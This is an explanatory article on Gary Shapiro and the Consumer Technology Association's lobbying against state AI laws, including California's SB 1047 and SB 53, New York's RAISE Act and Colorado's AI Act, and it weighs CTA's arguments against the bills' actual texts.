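# Gary Shapiro's opposition to state AI regulation and frontier-model bills

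## Gary Shapiro, his trade association and his case for innovation first

Gary Shapiro is an American lawyer, author and lobbyist who for 35 years ran the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), the US trade group that owns the CES technology show in Las Vegas. He is known for opposing state laws on artificial intelligence (AI) and holds that AI rules should be federal, light and based on risk. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, and Shapiro, then CTA's chief executive, praised it. He argued in a statement reprinted as *A Single Federal Standard Is Essential for America's AI Leadership* that only the federal government can set consistent guardrails for the whole country. Some of the disputed state measures, like California's SB 1047 of 2024, would put duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Others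 govern what employers, lenders or hospitals may do with AI.

### Career

As a law student in 1978, Shapiro worked for a firm that represented part of the Electronic Industries Association, from which CTA later split off. He also worked as an assistant to a member of Congress and as an associate at the law firm Squire Sanders. He moved in-house in 1981, according to the Consumer Technology Association (2026), though an earlier official biography gives 1982. He became general counsel, and in 1991 he took charge of what is now CTA.

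In 2024 Shapiro gave up the title of president to Kinsey Fabrizio, who had joined the staff in 2008. He stayed on as chief executive and, the trade paper TWICE reported, as her boss. On 1 January 2026 he also became executive chair, which makes him head of the board, and on 1 May 2026 Fabrizio succeeded him as chief executive. He remains a spokesman for CTA, but other people also speak for it on AI. Fabrizio, for instance, testified to Congress on AI in September 2025, when she was president and he was still chief executive.

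### Members and money

CTA lobbies, publishes technical standards and runs CES. Fabrizio (2025), in *Testimony of Kinsey Fabrizio*, put its membership at more than 1,200 companies, 80 percent of them startups or small and mid-sized businesses. Shapiro and his colleagues cite that share whenever critics describe their campaign as a favour to the technology giants.

The figure, however, counts each company equally, whatever its size or influence. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta are all members, according to Capital News Service's *Tech lobby uses glitzy electronics show to woo key House policymakers* (2024), an investigation by student journalists at the University of Maryland. An Amazon vice president, Steve Downer, chaired the governing board in 2025. The 2026 board, listed in the Consumer Technology Association's *CTA Board Members*, includes executives from AMD, Panasonic, Samsung, Sony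 and Best Buy, as well as people from much smaller firms such as Austere and Oxipital AI. But a bill aimed at the developers of frontier models directly affects very few of CTA's members, all of them among the largest.

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) gets most of its revenue from its trade show, CES. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2021), which covers 2020, lists $130.0 million in total revenue, including $121.4 million from CES (about 93 percent) and $5.2 million from membership dues (4 percent). The following year CES took place only online, and revenue fell to $25.5 million, according to the filings collected in ProPublica's *Consumer Technology Association*. Revenue was back up to $115.4 million by 2023, when CTA paid Shapiro $3.1 million before benefits.

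So CTA depends on income from companies that rent floor space to show new products, which gives it an interest in a steady flow of launches, whatever any single member wants from a legislature. It also has a formal duty to its members. On the same tax return, CTA describes its mission as promoting their "common business interests". Shapiro's job as its head is to advocate for those members. His arguments may still be right, but he is likely to pick evidence that suits his members, so readers have reason to check it.

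### The books

Shapiro has written four books on innovation. They are mostly about business, but in them he argues fairly consistently that new products make a country rich, that established interests try to stop them, and that government too often helps those interests.

*The Comeback* (2011) offers innovation as the way out of the slump that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Its most relevant story for AI regulation is the Betamax case, in which film studios sued to stop Sony from selling home video recorders. An appeals court ruled against Sony, and manufacturers and retailers formed the Home Recording Rights Coalition, which Shapiro later chaired, to fight the ruling. The Supreme Court sided with Sony in 1984, and the studios later earned a great deal from video. Shapiro started his career in this fight, which probably helps explain why he would distrust anyone who wants to restrict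 a technology before the public has had a chance to use it.

*Ninja Innovation* (2013) is a book of business strategies. One of its examples is CES, which outlasted a rival computer show, COMDEX. As Xconomy's *Seven Questions for the CEO of the Consumer Electronics Association* retells it, CES won partly by defining consumer electronics broadly enough to include the computing products on which COMDEX depended. The book discusses government mainly as a source of obstacles to talent. In the same Xconomy interview, Shapiro complained that most graduates of American science and engineering programs were now foreign-born noncitizens, and said the country had to "step up our game". CTA has supported skilled immigration ever since.

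*Ninja Future* (2019) covers the technologies then arriving, including AI, and which companies and countries would be ready for them. In the article announcing the book, Shapiro hoped that political leaders would respond to the backlash against technology companies in a way that "defends our national champions". His fullest statement on AI from that period is *Testimony of Gary Shapiro*, given to a House subcommittee in April 2018. He told the members that private leadership, government research and "light-touch regulation" had given America the internet, and that the same formula would work for AI. He also cited an OECD estimate that automation put 13 million American jobs at risk, and he raised the problems of bias and data security. He asked Congress not to single AI out for "unnecessary over-regulation" and did not mention state AI laws.

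*Pivot or Die* (2024) is about changing direction without giving up one's core beliefs, with examples such as Apple's move into mobile devices and Amazon's into cloud computing. The book also warns that old industries cling to outdated rules to keep newcomers out, according to *Safeguarding innovation from bureaucracy* from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian think tank. The institute's call for a "separation of tech and state" is its own interpretation of the book. In a GamesBeat interview the day before the 2024 presidential election, *Pivoting in politics, tech, antitrust and economic growth*, Shapiro said that small companies can pivot far quicker than big ones, which is why big ones like to buy them. He thought the private sector wanted nothing from government on generative AI except guardrails, and he called the federal approach under both Trump and Biden "very reasonable".

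Together, these points suggest a general argument against AI regulation. Nobody knows in advance which products will work. Firms find out by trying, and small firms try fastest. A rule that makes them seek approval or prepare paperwork before each attempt therefore does the most harm where the new ideas are. Adam Thierer, a policy researcher then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, popularised the term "permissionless innovation" for the underlying principle. In *Making the Case for Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2015) takes it to mean that people can innovate without first waiting for permission or clearance. CTA describes its own position in similar terms in the biography attached to Shapiro's 2018 testimony, which says it campaigns against burdens that "delay, restrict or ban products and services".

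Shapiro accepts some regulation. CTA wants a federal privacy law, and Fabrizio told Congress in 2025 that AI developers should meet baseline expectations on documentation and testing. Opening CES in January 2026, Shapiro said government should set "clear big goals" and clear guardrails and "let innovators and consumers figure out the rest", according to TWICE's *CES 2026*. He and his opponents disagree over what counts as a guardrail. A duty to test a model before release might be one, or it might be the kind of prior permission he objects to, and his general principle does not settle which. His argument about small firms also does little to counter a law that exempts them.

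### CES as a policy stage

CES gives Shapiro an event that officials want to attend, which few lobbyists have. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA)'s *CES 2026 Audit Shows Four Percent Growth in Participation* (2026) puts attendance in January 2026 at 148,392. Capital News Service found that between 2012 and 2023, CTA paid for House staff to attend about 400 times and for House members around 34 times. In 2024 it brought at least 42 House staffers, half of whom worked for members of the Energy and Commerce Committee or for the committee itself, which has the most say over technology law.

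At CES in January 2024, Tim Kurth, chief counsel to an Energy and Commerce subcommittee, told one audience that Congress should pass a federal privacy law before it legislated on AI. At a session on health technology, Conor Sheehey, of the Senate Finance Committee's staff, doubted that an "AI-specific approach" was needed. Both views suited CTA. Three months later Kurth's boss, the committee chair Cathy McMorris Rodgers, and her Senate counterpart published a draft privacy bill that would have overridden state privacy laws. The draft is weak evidence of CES's influence, since the industry and many members of Congress had wanted such a bill for years. A former Republican committee staffer who had attended several shows said of the panels to Capital News Service, "They're presenting a viewpoint." Shapiro answers the criticism by saying that the 2007 law on such trips, which CTA follows, is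 "extremely restrictive" and keeps lawmakers from learning about new technology.

Two years later, on 7 January 2026, Fabrizio interviewed Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, about state AI law on a CES stage. Kratsios said inconsistent state rules on AI raise compliance costs, particularly for startups and smaller firms, according to Washington AI Network's *U.S. Government Takes Center Stage at CES 2026* (2026). MeriTalk reported that he also said the administration would send Congress a national legislative framework that year that would be "pro-innovation" and look out for children.

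A week later Kratsios appeared before a House subcommittee chaired by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican whose trip to CES in 2022 CTA had funded. In a statement that Shapiro and Fabrizio sent the subcommittee for the hearing, the Consumer Technology Association (2026) cited the conversation in Las Vegas and praised the administration for seeking an end to the "state-by-state patchwork" of AI regulation. The administration and CTA already agreed, but the show gave them a public occasion to say so, which CTA could then cite to Congress. Shapiro does not always agree with the White House. In his keynote at the same show, he attacked trade restrictions and "shifting tariffs", to applause.

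### Europe as the warning

Shapiro and his colleagues cite Europe as an example of where heavy regulation leads. He made this case in an April 2024 op-ed for RealClearWorld, *Rather than Innovating on its Own, Europe is Kneecapping American Tech*. He wrote that 36 of the world's fifty largest technology companies were American and three were European, and that Europe had not produced a $100 billion technology company in 30 years. He blamed lawmakers who "regulate first and ask questions later" and criticized laws including the EU's AI Act and its Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms.

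The gap is real, but the AI Act cannot have caused it. The Act entered into force in August 2024, four months after the op-ed, and the 30 years Shapiro describes came before it. When the law was still a proposal, Technology Liberation Front's *Why the Future of AI Will Not Be Invented in Europe* (2022) called the expert consensus on Europe's prospects in emerging technology "dismal". A more plausible claim is that the damage came from a habit of regulating, of which the AI Act is the latest product. That is much harder to establish, because European startups face other handicaps, including shallower capital markets and many national markets instead of one large one. Shapiro also notes in the op-ed that CTA's own 2023 international scorecard ranked the EU an "Innovation Champion", which is awkward for his argument.

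CTA went further a year later, asserting in a letter to the Speaker of the House on 20 May 2025 that Europe's AI regulations "have already stifled innovation" (Consumer Technology Association, 2025). Three officers of CTA's Entrepreneur Council, but not Shapiro, signed the letter, which supported a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The word "already" is questionable because very little of the AI Act applied when the letter was sent. Its bans on a short list of practices, such as social scoring, had taken effect on 2 February 2025, together with a duty on companies to see that their staff understood the AI they used. Regulators could not impose fines for breaking the bans until August, when the duties on developers of general-purpose models also began. Most of the duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring were not due until August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission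 proposed postponing the high-risk duties, in some cases to 2028.

A law can do harm before it applies if companies change their plans in anticipation, and this is the best reading of the letter. There is some evidence for it. Fortune (2023) reported that in June 2023 a group of executives signed an open letter warning that the draft Act could make Europe lose its chance in the AI productivity race. Their warning was a forecast by interested parties, though, and it cites no cancelled products.

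Fabrizio made a more concrete claim in her September 2025 testimony to Congress. Calling the AI Act a "cautionary tale", she said companies were restricting the rollout of features in Europe to avoid trouble with EU regulations. She named no product. The two best-known cases from 2024 fit her description, but other laws were responsible. Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features that June and cited the Digital Markets Act. Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant the same month after the Irish data protection regulator objected to its plan to train on users' posts, an issue under Europe's privacy law. Both products had reached the EU by April 2025, before CTA sent its letter. European rules did delay new AI products by months, so Shapiro's broad complaint holds. But these cases are of little use as evidence about the effects of an AI statute, which is what an American legislator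 weighing a state AI bill would want.

His strongest example comes from antitrust rather than AI law. In the 2024 op-ed he complained that European antitrust officials, with American help, had stopped Amazon from buying iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and left iRobot to face Chinese competitors alone. In December 2025 iRobot filed for bankruptcy and agreed to a takeover by its Chinese manufacturer.

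Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, shares Shapiro's concern. He said Europe has "no AI and a lot of regulation", as quoted in Roll Call's *Overregulation Is Undermining Europe in the Global Tech Race and Empowering China* (2025). The European Commission's wish to postpone its own rules is stronger evidence for Shapiro's view, because the Commission proposed the AI Act. Bloomberg Law's *We Need to Stop Pretending That AI Regulation Stifles Innovation* (2025), an opinion piece by a privacy specialist, argues instead that rules like the AI Act help adoption, because people share data with systems they trust. That is also a prediction, and the Act had hardly begun to apply when the piece appeared.

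Even if Europe's AI Act turns out as badly as Shapiro expects, the lesson for his dispute with the states is less clear than CTA makes it. The Act is a single rulebook for 27 countries and sorts AI systems by risk, and in both respects it resembles what CTA wants from Congress. The European example is evidence against strict rules at any level of government, and gives no particular reason to prefer federal rules to those of California or Colorado.

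## Opposition to frontier-model bills in California and New York

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill to keep the largest AI models from causing disasters. CTA opposed it and, in 2025, two successors, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Shapiro put his name to a statement on the veto of SB 1047 and to a letter against SB 53. Other CTA staff signed the group's memorandum on the New York bill.

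### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on extra data), if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" or materially help someone cause one, and take reasonable care to prevent that. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026,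 hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance.

Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or by a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition covered other harms of comparable severity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

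The attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or put the public in imminent danger, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol and how that protocol compared with those of similar developers. A developer would not have owed these penalties merely because someone used its model to do harm.

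### CTA's case for a veto

On 30 August 2024, CTA (2024) and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), another trade group, asked Governor Gavin Newsom for a veto in a letter that no individual signed.

Their best argument was that the bill assumed developers could assure the safety of their models, when nobody had standards for measuring the risk of misuse or error in a frontier model. The bill did tell developers to consider industry best practice and guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, which was then working on tests for frontier models. Wiener also replied to critics that the duties followed practices leading developers had pioneered, according to the legislative analyses in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). Still, a company deciding whether to release a model would have had to guess what a court might later find reasonable. The timetable made this worse, because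 yearly audits were due to begin in January 2026, a year before the state's deadline for setting auditing standards.

CTA and SIIA were less convincing when they wrote that developers would have to "anticipate and mitigate every way that their models could be misused". The bill required reasonable care against critical harms, and developers had no duty to foresee that students would cheat or that scammers would write better emails. However, the clause on other harms of comparable gravity left the list of critical harms somewhat open.

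The two groups also wanted the law to target "bad actors themselves" instead of well-intentioned developers. SB 1047 would have left every existing law against bad actors in place. But punishment does little to deter someone willing to kill thousands, and that person could never pay for the damage. Also, only the developer can test a model before anyone else has it. California law already holds people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, so expecting care from a developer was not new.

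The letter also warned, without offering evidence, that the bill would drive users to "less safe foreign models" and innovators out of California. SB 1047 defined a developer by what it trained and made no exception for companies outside the state, so moving to Texas would not by itself have exempted a company. California would have found it much harder to enforce the law against a foreign laboratory whose model anyone could download, so the warning about foreign models has some merit.

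CTA and SIIA preferred to leave the lead to the AI Safety Institute, which worked with developers voluntarily. In a hearing transcript from CalMatters, Wiener responded that he would have welcomed a federal law, but Congress had failed for years to act on social media and data privacy. He added that an executive order "can be revoked in a heartbeat". President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That June his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but developers could still legally ignore its guidance.

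### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In a statement CTA (2024) released the next day, Shapiro, then its chief executive, said the governor had "made the right decision" and that the bill would have "created barriers for developers and worsened the state's budget deficit". He called for a national framework instead of a "confusing patchwork of state-level AI bills".

His budget claim is true, but the amount was small. State agencies told the legislature that new oversight bodies would cost $5 million to $10 million a year and that CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, would cost about $7.5 million, according to the analyses in CalMatters. Enforcement might have added a few million more. California's Legislative Analyst projected a deficit in the tens of billions of dollars over the next several years, so the bill would have added a fraction of one percent. Even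 that is probably too high, because the estimate included a Frontier Model Division that lawmakers later cut from the bill, and CalCompute could not begin until they voted separate money for it.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave different reasons, objecting that the bill regulated models by size and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a "false sense of security". He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He also rejected Shapiro's main point, writing that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. If small models are as dangerous as Newsom feared, the remedy is a broader law than SB 1047, while Shapiro wanted no state law of this kind.

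The industry was divided over the California bill that Shapiro opposed. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, but Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, how the state should regulate frontier models. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to follow their advice. It dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases and would instead require large developers to publish their policies for managing catastrophic risk, and to report on each new model and on serious incidents.

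On 12 August 2025 Shapiro, still CTA's chief executive, and Fabrizio, then its president, asked Newsom to veto SB 53 and four bills on other uses of AI. In their letter (CTA 2025), they acknowledged Wiener's "meaningful engagement with industry" but argued that rules for a technology of such strategic importance should be federal. They also warned that if any one of the five bills became law, it would probably lower California's place in the Innovation Scorecard, in which CTA itself ranks states by how friendly it finds their technology policies.

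They made four specific objections to SB 53. The table compares each with the July version of the bill, as described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), and with the law Newsom signed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| CTA's objection | The bill in July 2025 | The law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Every year from 2030 | No audits |
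| Timing and scope of transparency reports | Results of risk assessments, due by release | Summaries of those results, due by release |
| Measuring computing power by cost | A count of operations | A count of operations |
| Definition of "catastrophic risk" | Over 100 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, from an incident or course of conduct | Over 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |

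CTA got everything it wanted on audits and part of what it wanted on transparency. The signed law lets developers redact trade secrets and include the required information in the technical document they usually publish with a new model anyway. The deadline did not change, but a report published on release day gives competitors little that they could not soon learn from the model itself.

The complaint about cost fits SB 1047, which had a $100 million cost threshold, much better than SB 53. By July, SB 53's thresholds were based on computing operations and, after a committee amendment, the developer's revenue. Shapiro and Fabrizio seem to have been objecting to a provision that was no longer in the bill.

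Lawmakers broadened the definition of catastrophic risk by halving the number of victims required, but narrowed it by removing a broad reference to models that "assist in a cyberattack", which left only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The other categories are expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes that a model commits on its own, and escape from its developer's or user's control. CTA's August criticism that the definition was "vague and overly broad" is hard to sustain against the final text, although deciding whether a model materially contributed to a harm still requires judgment.

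Opponents won other concessions. The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use internally, though they must send the state confidential summaries. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed these changes to "opposition concerns". The committee listed several trade groups as opponents but not CTA, so it is unclear how much the letter to Newsom contributed. Newsom signed the bill, which Anthropic supported, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047 and despite CTA's central demand that states leave regulation of frontier models to the federal government.

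### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a bill closer to SB 1047. Three days earlier, Michael Petricone and J. David Grossman, two of CTA's policy executives, had signed CTA's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025). Shapiro did not sign it, but he and Fabrizio repeated its main complaints in their August letter to Newsom.

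Petricone and Grossman argued that the definition of "critical harm" gave developers the "near-impossible task of predicting every hypothetical downstream use" of a model. Like the foresight argument from 2024, this is an exaggeration. The bill that passed set the threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. It held a developer responsible for another person's misuse of its model only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm. They also called the definition of a "safety incident" ambiguous, said that the bill would endanger open models, and objected that there were not enough auditors for the required checks.

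Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, after she and the legislature agreed to bring it much closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, down from up to $10 million in the bill that passed in June 2025.

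CTA's objections to the earlier bill therefore carry less weight against the law New York enacted. One remaining difference from California is the deadline for reporting an incident, which is normally 15 days under SB 53. A company can satisfy both states by meeting New York's shorter deadline, which is inconvenient but hardly an obstacle to building a model.

### Are there enough auditors?

CTA objected to audits in all three disputes. Petricone and Grossman wrote in June 2025 that "an adequate industry of such auditors does not yet exist" and that there was no consensus on the standards auditors should apply.

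This was about right as a description of mid-2025, and supporters of audits largely agreed. California's Assembly committee called the industry "nascent" and for that reason proposed waiting until 2030. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes another bill, which would have enrolled AI auditors with the state and set minimum standards for their work. Both proposals were ways to deal with a shortage of auditors, but CTA treated the shortage as a reason to have no requirement at all, even one more than four years away. That argument is weak because auditors have little reason to train staff for work that nobody has to buy.

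Outside evaluators gained considerably more access to AI companies in 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. A month later, OpenAI described similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These evaluators publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

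Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls it the first state law to do so. In December 2026 the White House said that six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The Trump administration's support for audits makes it harder for CTA to keep dismissing them as a bad idea from state legislatures.

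Part of the objection still holds. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that the supply of qualified people is still small. Standards are also still late, since the White House wants auditors in place a month before its minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due. But SB 1047 and the July version of SB 53 called for auditors to check whether a company followed the law, which is closer to ordinary compliance work than testing a model for dangerous abilities is. The shortage of experts who can judge a frontier model was therefore a somewhat weaker argument against those bills than CTA supposed.

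### Small firms and open models

Shapiro's broader case against regulation rests on its effects on small companies, many of which did oppose SB 1047. The Senate's analysis lists Y Combinator, which funds startups, and dozens of young companies among the opponents. Their worry was genuine, but the bill would have required almost none of them to do anything. Wiener pointed out that the vast majority of AI startups, and every company that only built applications on other people's models, would have had "zero new duties". Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, said that no publicly known model was yet large enough to be covered.

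The later laws distinguish developers by revenue. Under SB 53, a company with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must still report critical incidents and publish basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses, but it need not publish a safety framework. A startup that adapts someone else's frontier model is not covered unless its own training uses more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold will become cheaper to reach as computing costs fall, and SB 53 states that further legislation may be needed for smaller developers. Small firms therefore have little reason to object to the current thresholds, though they have some reason to watch for changes.

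Thresholds do not fully address CTA's concern about open models, which anyone can download and modify. Startups that build on these models can lose out if a large developer decides that publishing one is too risky. That fear was reasonable under SB 1047. The bill's shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, but the developer's duty to take reasonable care extended to copies in other people's hands, including many modified ones. A developer can do very little about what others do with a model once it is published, so a cautious company might well have kept its model closed.

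SB 53 creates no comparable duty. It requires developers to publish their policies, follow them and report safety incidents, and a company can do all of that and still release an open model. CTA's argument was strong against SB 1047 and had some force against New York's bill as it passed the legislature, but it has little force against SB 53.

### What Shapiro has said about catastrophic risk

The value of these laws depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is, and Shapiro has said very little about that. In his statement on the veto, he referred to "managing risk" in general terms. In August 2025 he signed a letter that criticized SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk without offering a better one. In his 2018 testimony to Congress, he discussed jobs, bias and data security. A limited search found no public statement by him on whether AI could cause human extinction, though he may have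 made one.

Others in the debate said more about the risk of catastrophe. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that also opposed SB 1047, dismissed the feared disasters as "speculative fiction" with no basis in reality. The Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, cited a 2023 statement in which hundreds of experts and industry leaders called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It also quoted METR's view that developers now needed to check carefully whether new models could cause catastrophic harm.

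CTA took a middle position in 2024, when it and SIIA called AI safety "a critical issue for policymakers at all levels of government" but argued that SB 1047 would make AI less safe. Shapiro could believe that catastrophe is very unlikely, which would justify opposing almost any frontier-model law. He could instead believe that it is a serious danger only Washington can handle, but then it would be urgent to pass a strong federal law and harder to justify blocking the states until Congress does.

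## Colorado's AI Act and other state bills on how AI is used

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive law on how companies use AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, whether or not they trained the model themselves. The law, SB 24-205, is usually called the Colorado AI Act. CTA opposed it, and Shapiro asked the governor to delay it. The state replaced it two years after passing it, before it had taken effect.

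### What SB 24-205 required

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone. These decisions concern education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Most of the bill's duties dealt with "algorithmic discrimination", which is unlawful treatment or impact that disfavors people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait.

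Suppose an employer with 200 staff buys software that scores 400 job applications and sends the best 20 to a recruiter. The software is high-risk under the act because its scores can change who gets the job, even though a person makes the final choice. The vendor would have had to take reasonable care to protect applicants from known or foreseeable discrimination. It would also have had to tell the employer what kind of data trained the software, what its limits were and how the vendor had evaluated it for bias. If the vendor found that the software had probably discriminated, it would have had to inform the attorney general and its customers within 90 days.

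The employer would also have owed reasonable care. It would have needed a risk-management program, a written impact assessment at least once a year and a yearly check for discrimination. It would have had to tell applicants about the software before making a decision. Rejected applicants could have learned the main reasons for the decision, including how much the software contributed. They could also have corrected wrong data and appealed, with a human reviewing the appeal where technically feasible.

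A firm with fewer than 50 employees could have skipped the program and the assessment if it used the software as intended, did not train it on its own data and passed on the vendor's assessment. It would still have had to give applicants the notices and the appeal. CTA's concern about small companies was therefore better founded here than in the debate over frontier-model bills. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to The Colorado Sun (2025).

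### The campaign for delay

Shapiro, then CTA's chief executive, called for "a clear national AI policy with guardrails" on 15 May 2024, two days before Governor Jared Polis signed the bill. *Consumer Technology Association Statement on Majority Leader Schumer's AI Roadmap* (Fellinger, 2024) adds that CTA had opposed bills in Colorado, California and Connecticut, and that fragmented state laws keep out smaller companies.

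Colorado's sponsors had tried to avoid a patchwork of state laws by moving the same bill as legislators in Connecticut, where it failed. In AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), sixteen organizations, not including CTA, called the effort "valiant" but complained that Colorado businesses had to watch amendments in Connecticut to learn what to expect in their own state.

Colorado's leaders also had doubts about the Act. Polis warned of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed it. That June, he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the chief sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised to address some of the concerns, according to IAPP's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*. The Act was due to take effect in February 2026, but the legislature failed to agree on changes in its 2025 session.

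On 19 May 2025 Shapiro (2025) asked Polis to have a special session consider delaying the law until 2027. Without a delay, he argued, companies would spend the rest of the year preparing to comply with a law that might change. This was a good argument for a delay, since the state's leaders had promised changes, but it was not a reason to weaken the law.

Polis called the session for August, mainly to close a state budget shortfall. Rodriguez proposed the AI Sunshine Act, which would have replaced much of the 2024 law with disclosure rules. On 20 August, a day after the draft appeared, Shapiro and Fabrizio wrote to Rodriguez that it was "not a workable solution" (Consumer Technology Association, 2025). They welcomed the end of impact assessments. They also liked that only the attorney general could enforce the draft and that individuals could not sue, though both provisions were already in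 the 2024 Act.

They objected mainly to two provisions. The first was a right for individuals to see and correct the data behind a decision, and they called much of this requirement infeasible. That claim is hard to accept in full, because the 2024 Act already let people correct wrong data and credit bureaus have handled such requests for decades. The second was a duty to disclose the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced a decision. Their case against this was stronger, because a simple scoring formula lists the weight of each characteristic but a large neural network has no such list, and methods for estimating what influenced its output can disagree.

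By the evening of Sunday 24 August, legislators seemed close to a deal with consumer advocates and the industry. It would have changed how the law divided liability between developers and the companies that use their systems, according to Alamosa Citizen's *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state's AI law*. The deal had collapsed by Monday morning. Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 law, blamed big technology companies, which she said "do not want any liability". Rodriguez cut his bill down to a delay until 30 June 2026, and it passed the House 48–14 and the Senate 29–3. CTA had wanted the delay to be at least six months longer. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* argued that this was no victory for the large companies because the Act was "still standing", and it remained so for another nine months.

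### "Every possible harmful use"

In *Trump gets it right on AI* (Washington Examiner, October 2025), Shapiro wrote that Colorado would soon "require large AI platforms to test for every possible harmful use", but almost every part of that claim is wrong.

The Act applied to companies of any size that built or used high-risk systems, not just large platforms. It generally excluded chatbots that only answer questions, provided their terms of use banned discriminatory or harmful content. Companies had to guard only against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination. For developers, this duty of care covered only the "intended and contracted uses" of a system.

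The closest match in the law's text is a requirement that developers document a system's foreseeable uses and its known harmful uses. Developers also had to explain how they had evaluated the system for discrimination, so in practice they would have needed to test for it. Shapiro could fairly have written that Colorado would make companies check their hiring and lending software for bias every year, which many readers would have found reasonable.

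### The case for the law

The industry argues that such laws are unnecessary because discrimination is already illegal, whatever technology a company uses. Thirteen consumer, labor and civil rights groups, including the ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado AFL-CIO and Consumer Reports, responded to this argument in their *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter* of late 2024. They argued that people often can't complain about biased software because they don't know a company is using it to judge them, and that companies have good reasons not to tell them.

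They pointed to New York City's ordinance on AI in hiring, which applies only where the software dominates the decision. Researchers found that companies had almost entirely ignored it. An employer could decide for itself that its managers had the final say and disclose nothing, and outsiders had no way to check.

The groups thought the Act did not go far enough. According to Consumer Reports, the changes they wanted included a ban on discriminatory systems and a right for consumers to sue. They also wanted to narrow the small-business exemption. Their case for notice is strong because the other rights depend on it. The case for yearly impact assessments is less certain, because each company could have written its own and only the attorney general could have demanded to see it.

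### What replaced it

In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Act, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Weiser agreed to delay enforcing the Act while the court considered xAI's request. Meanwhile, a working group that Polis had formed produced a new bill, SB 26-189, which he signed on 14 May 2026.

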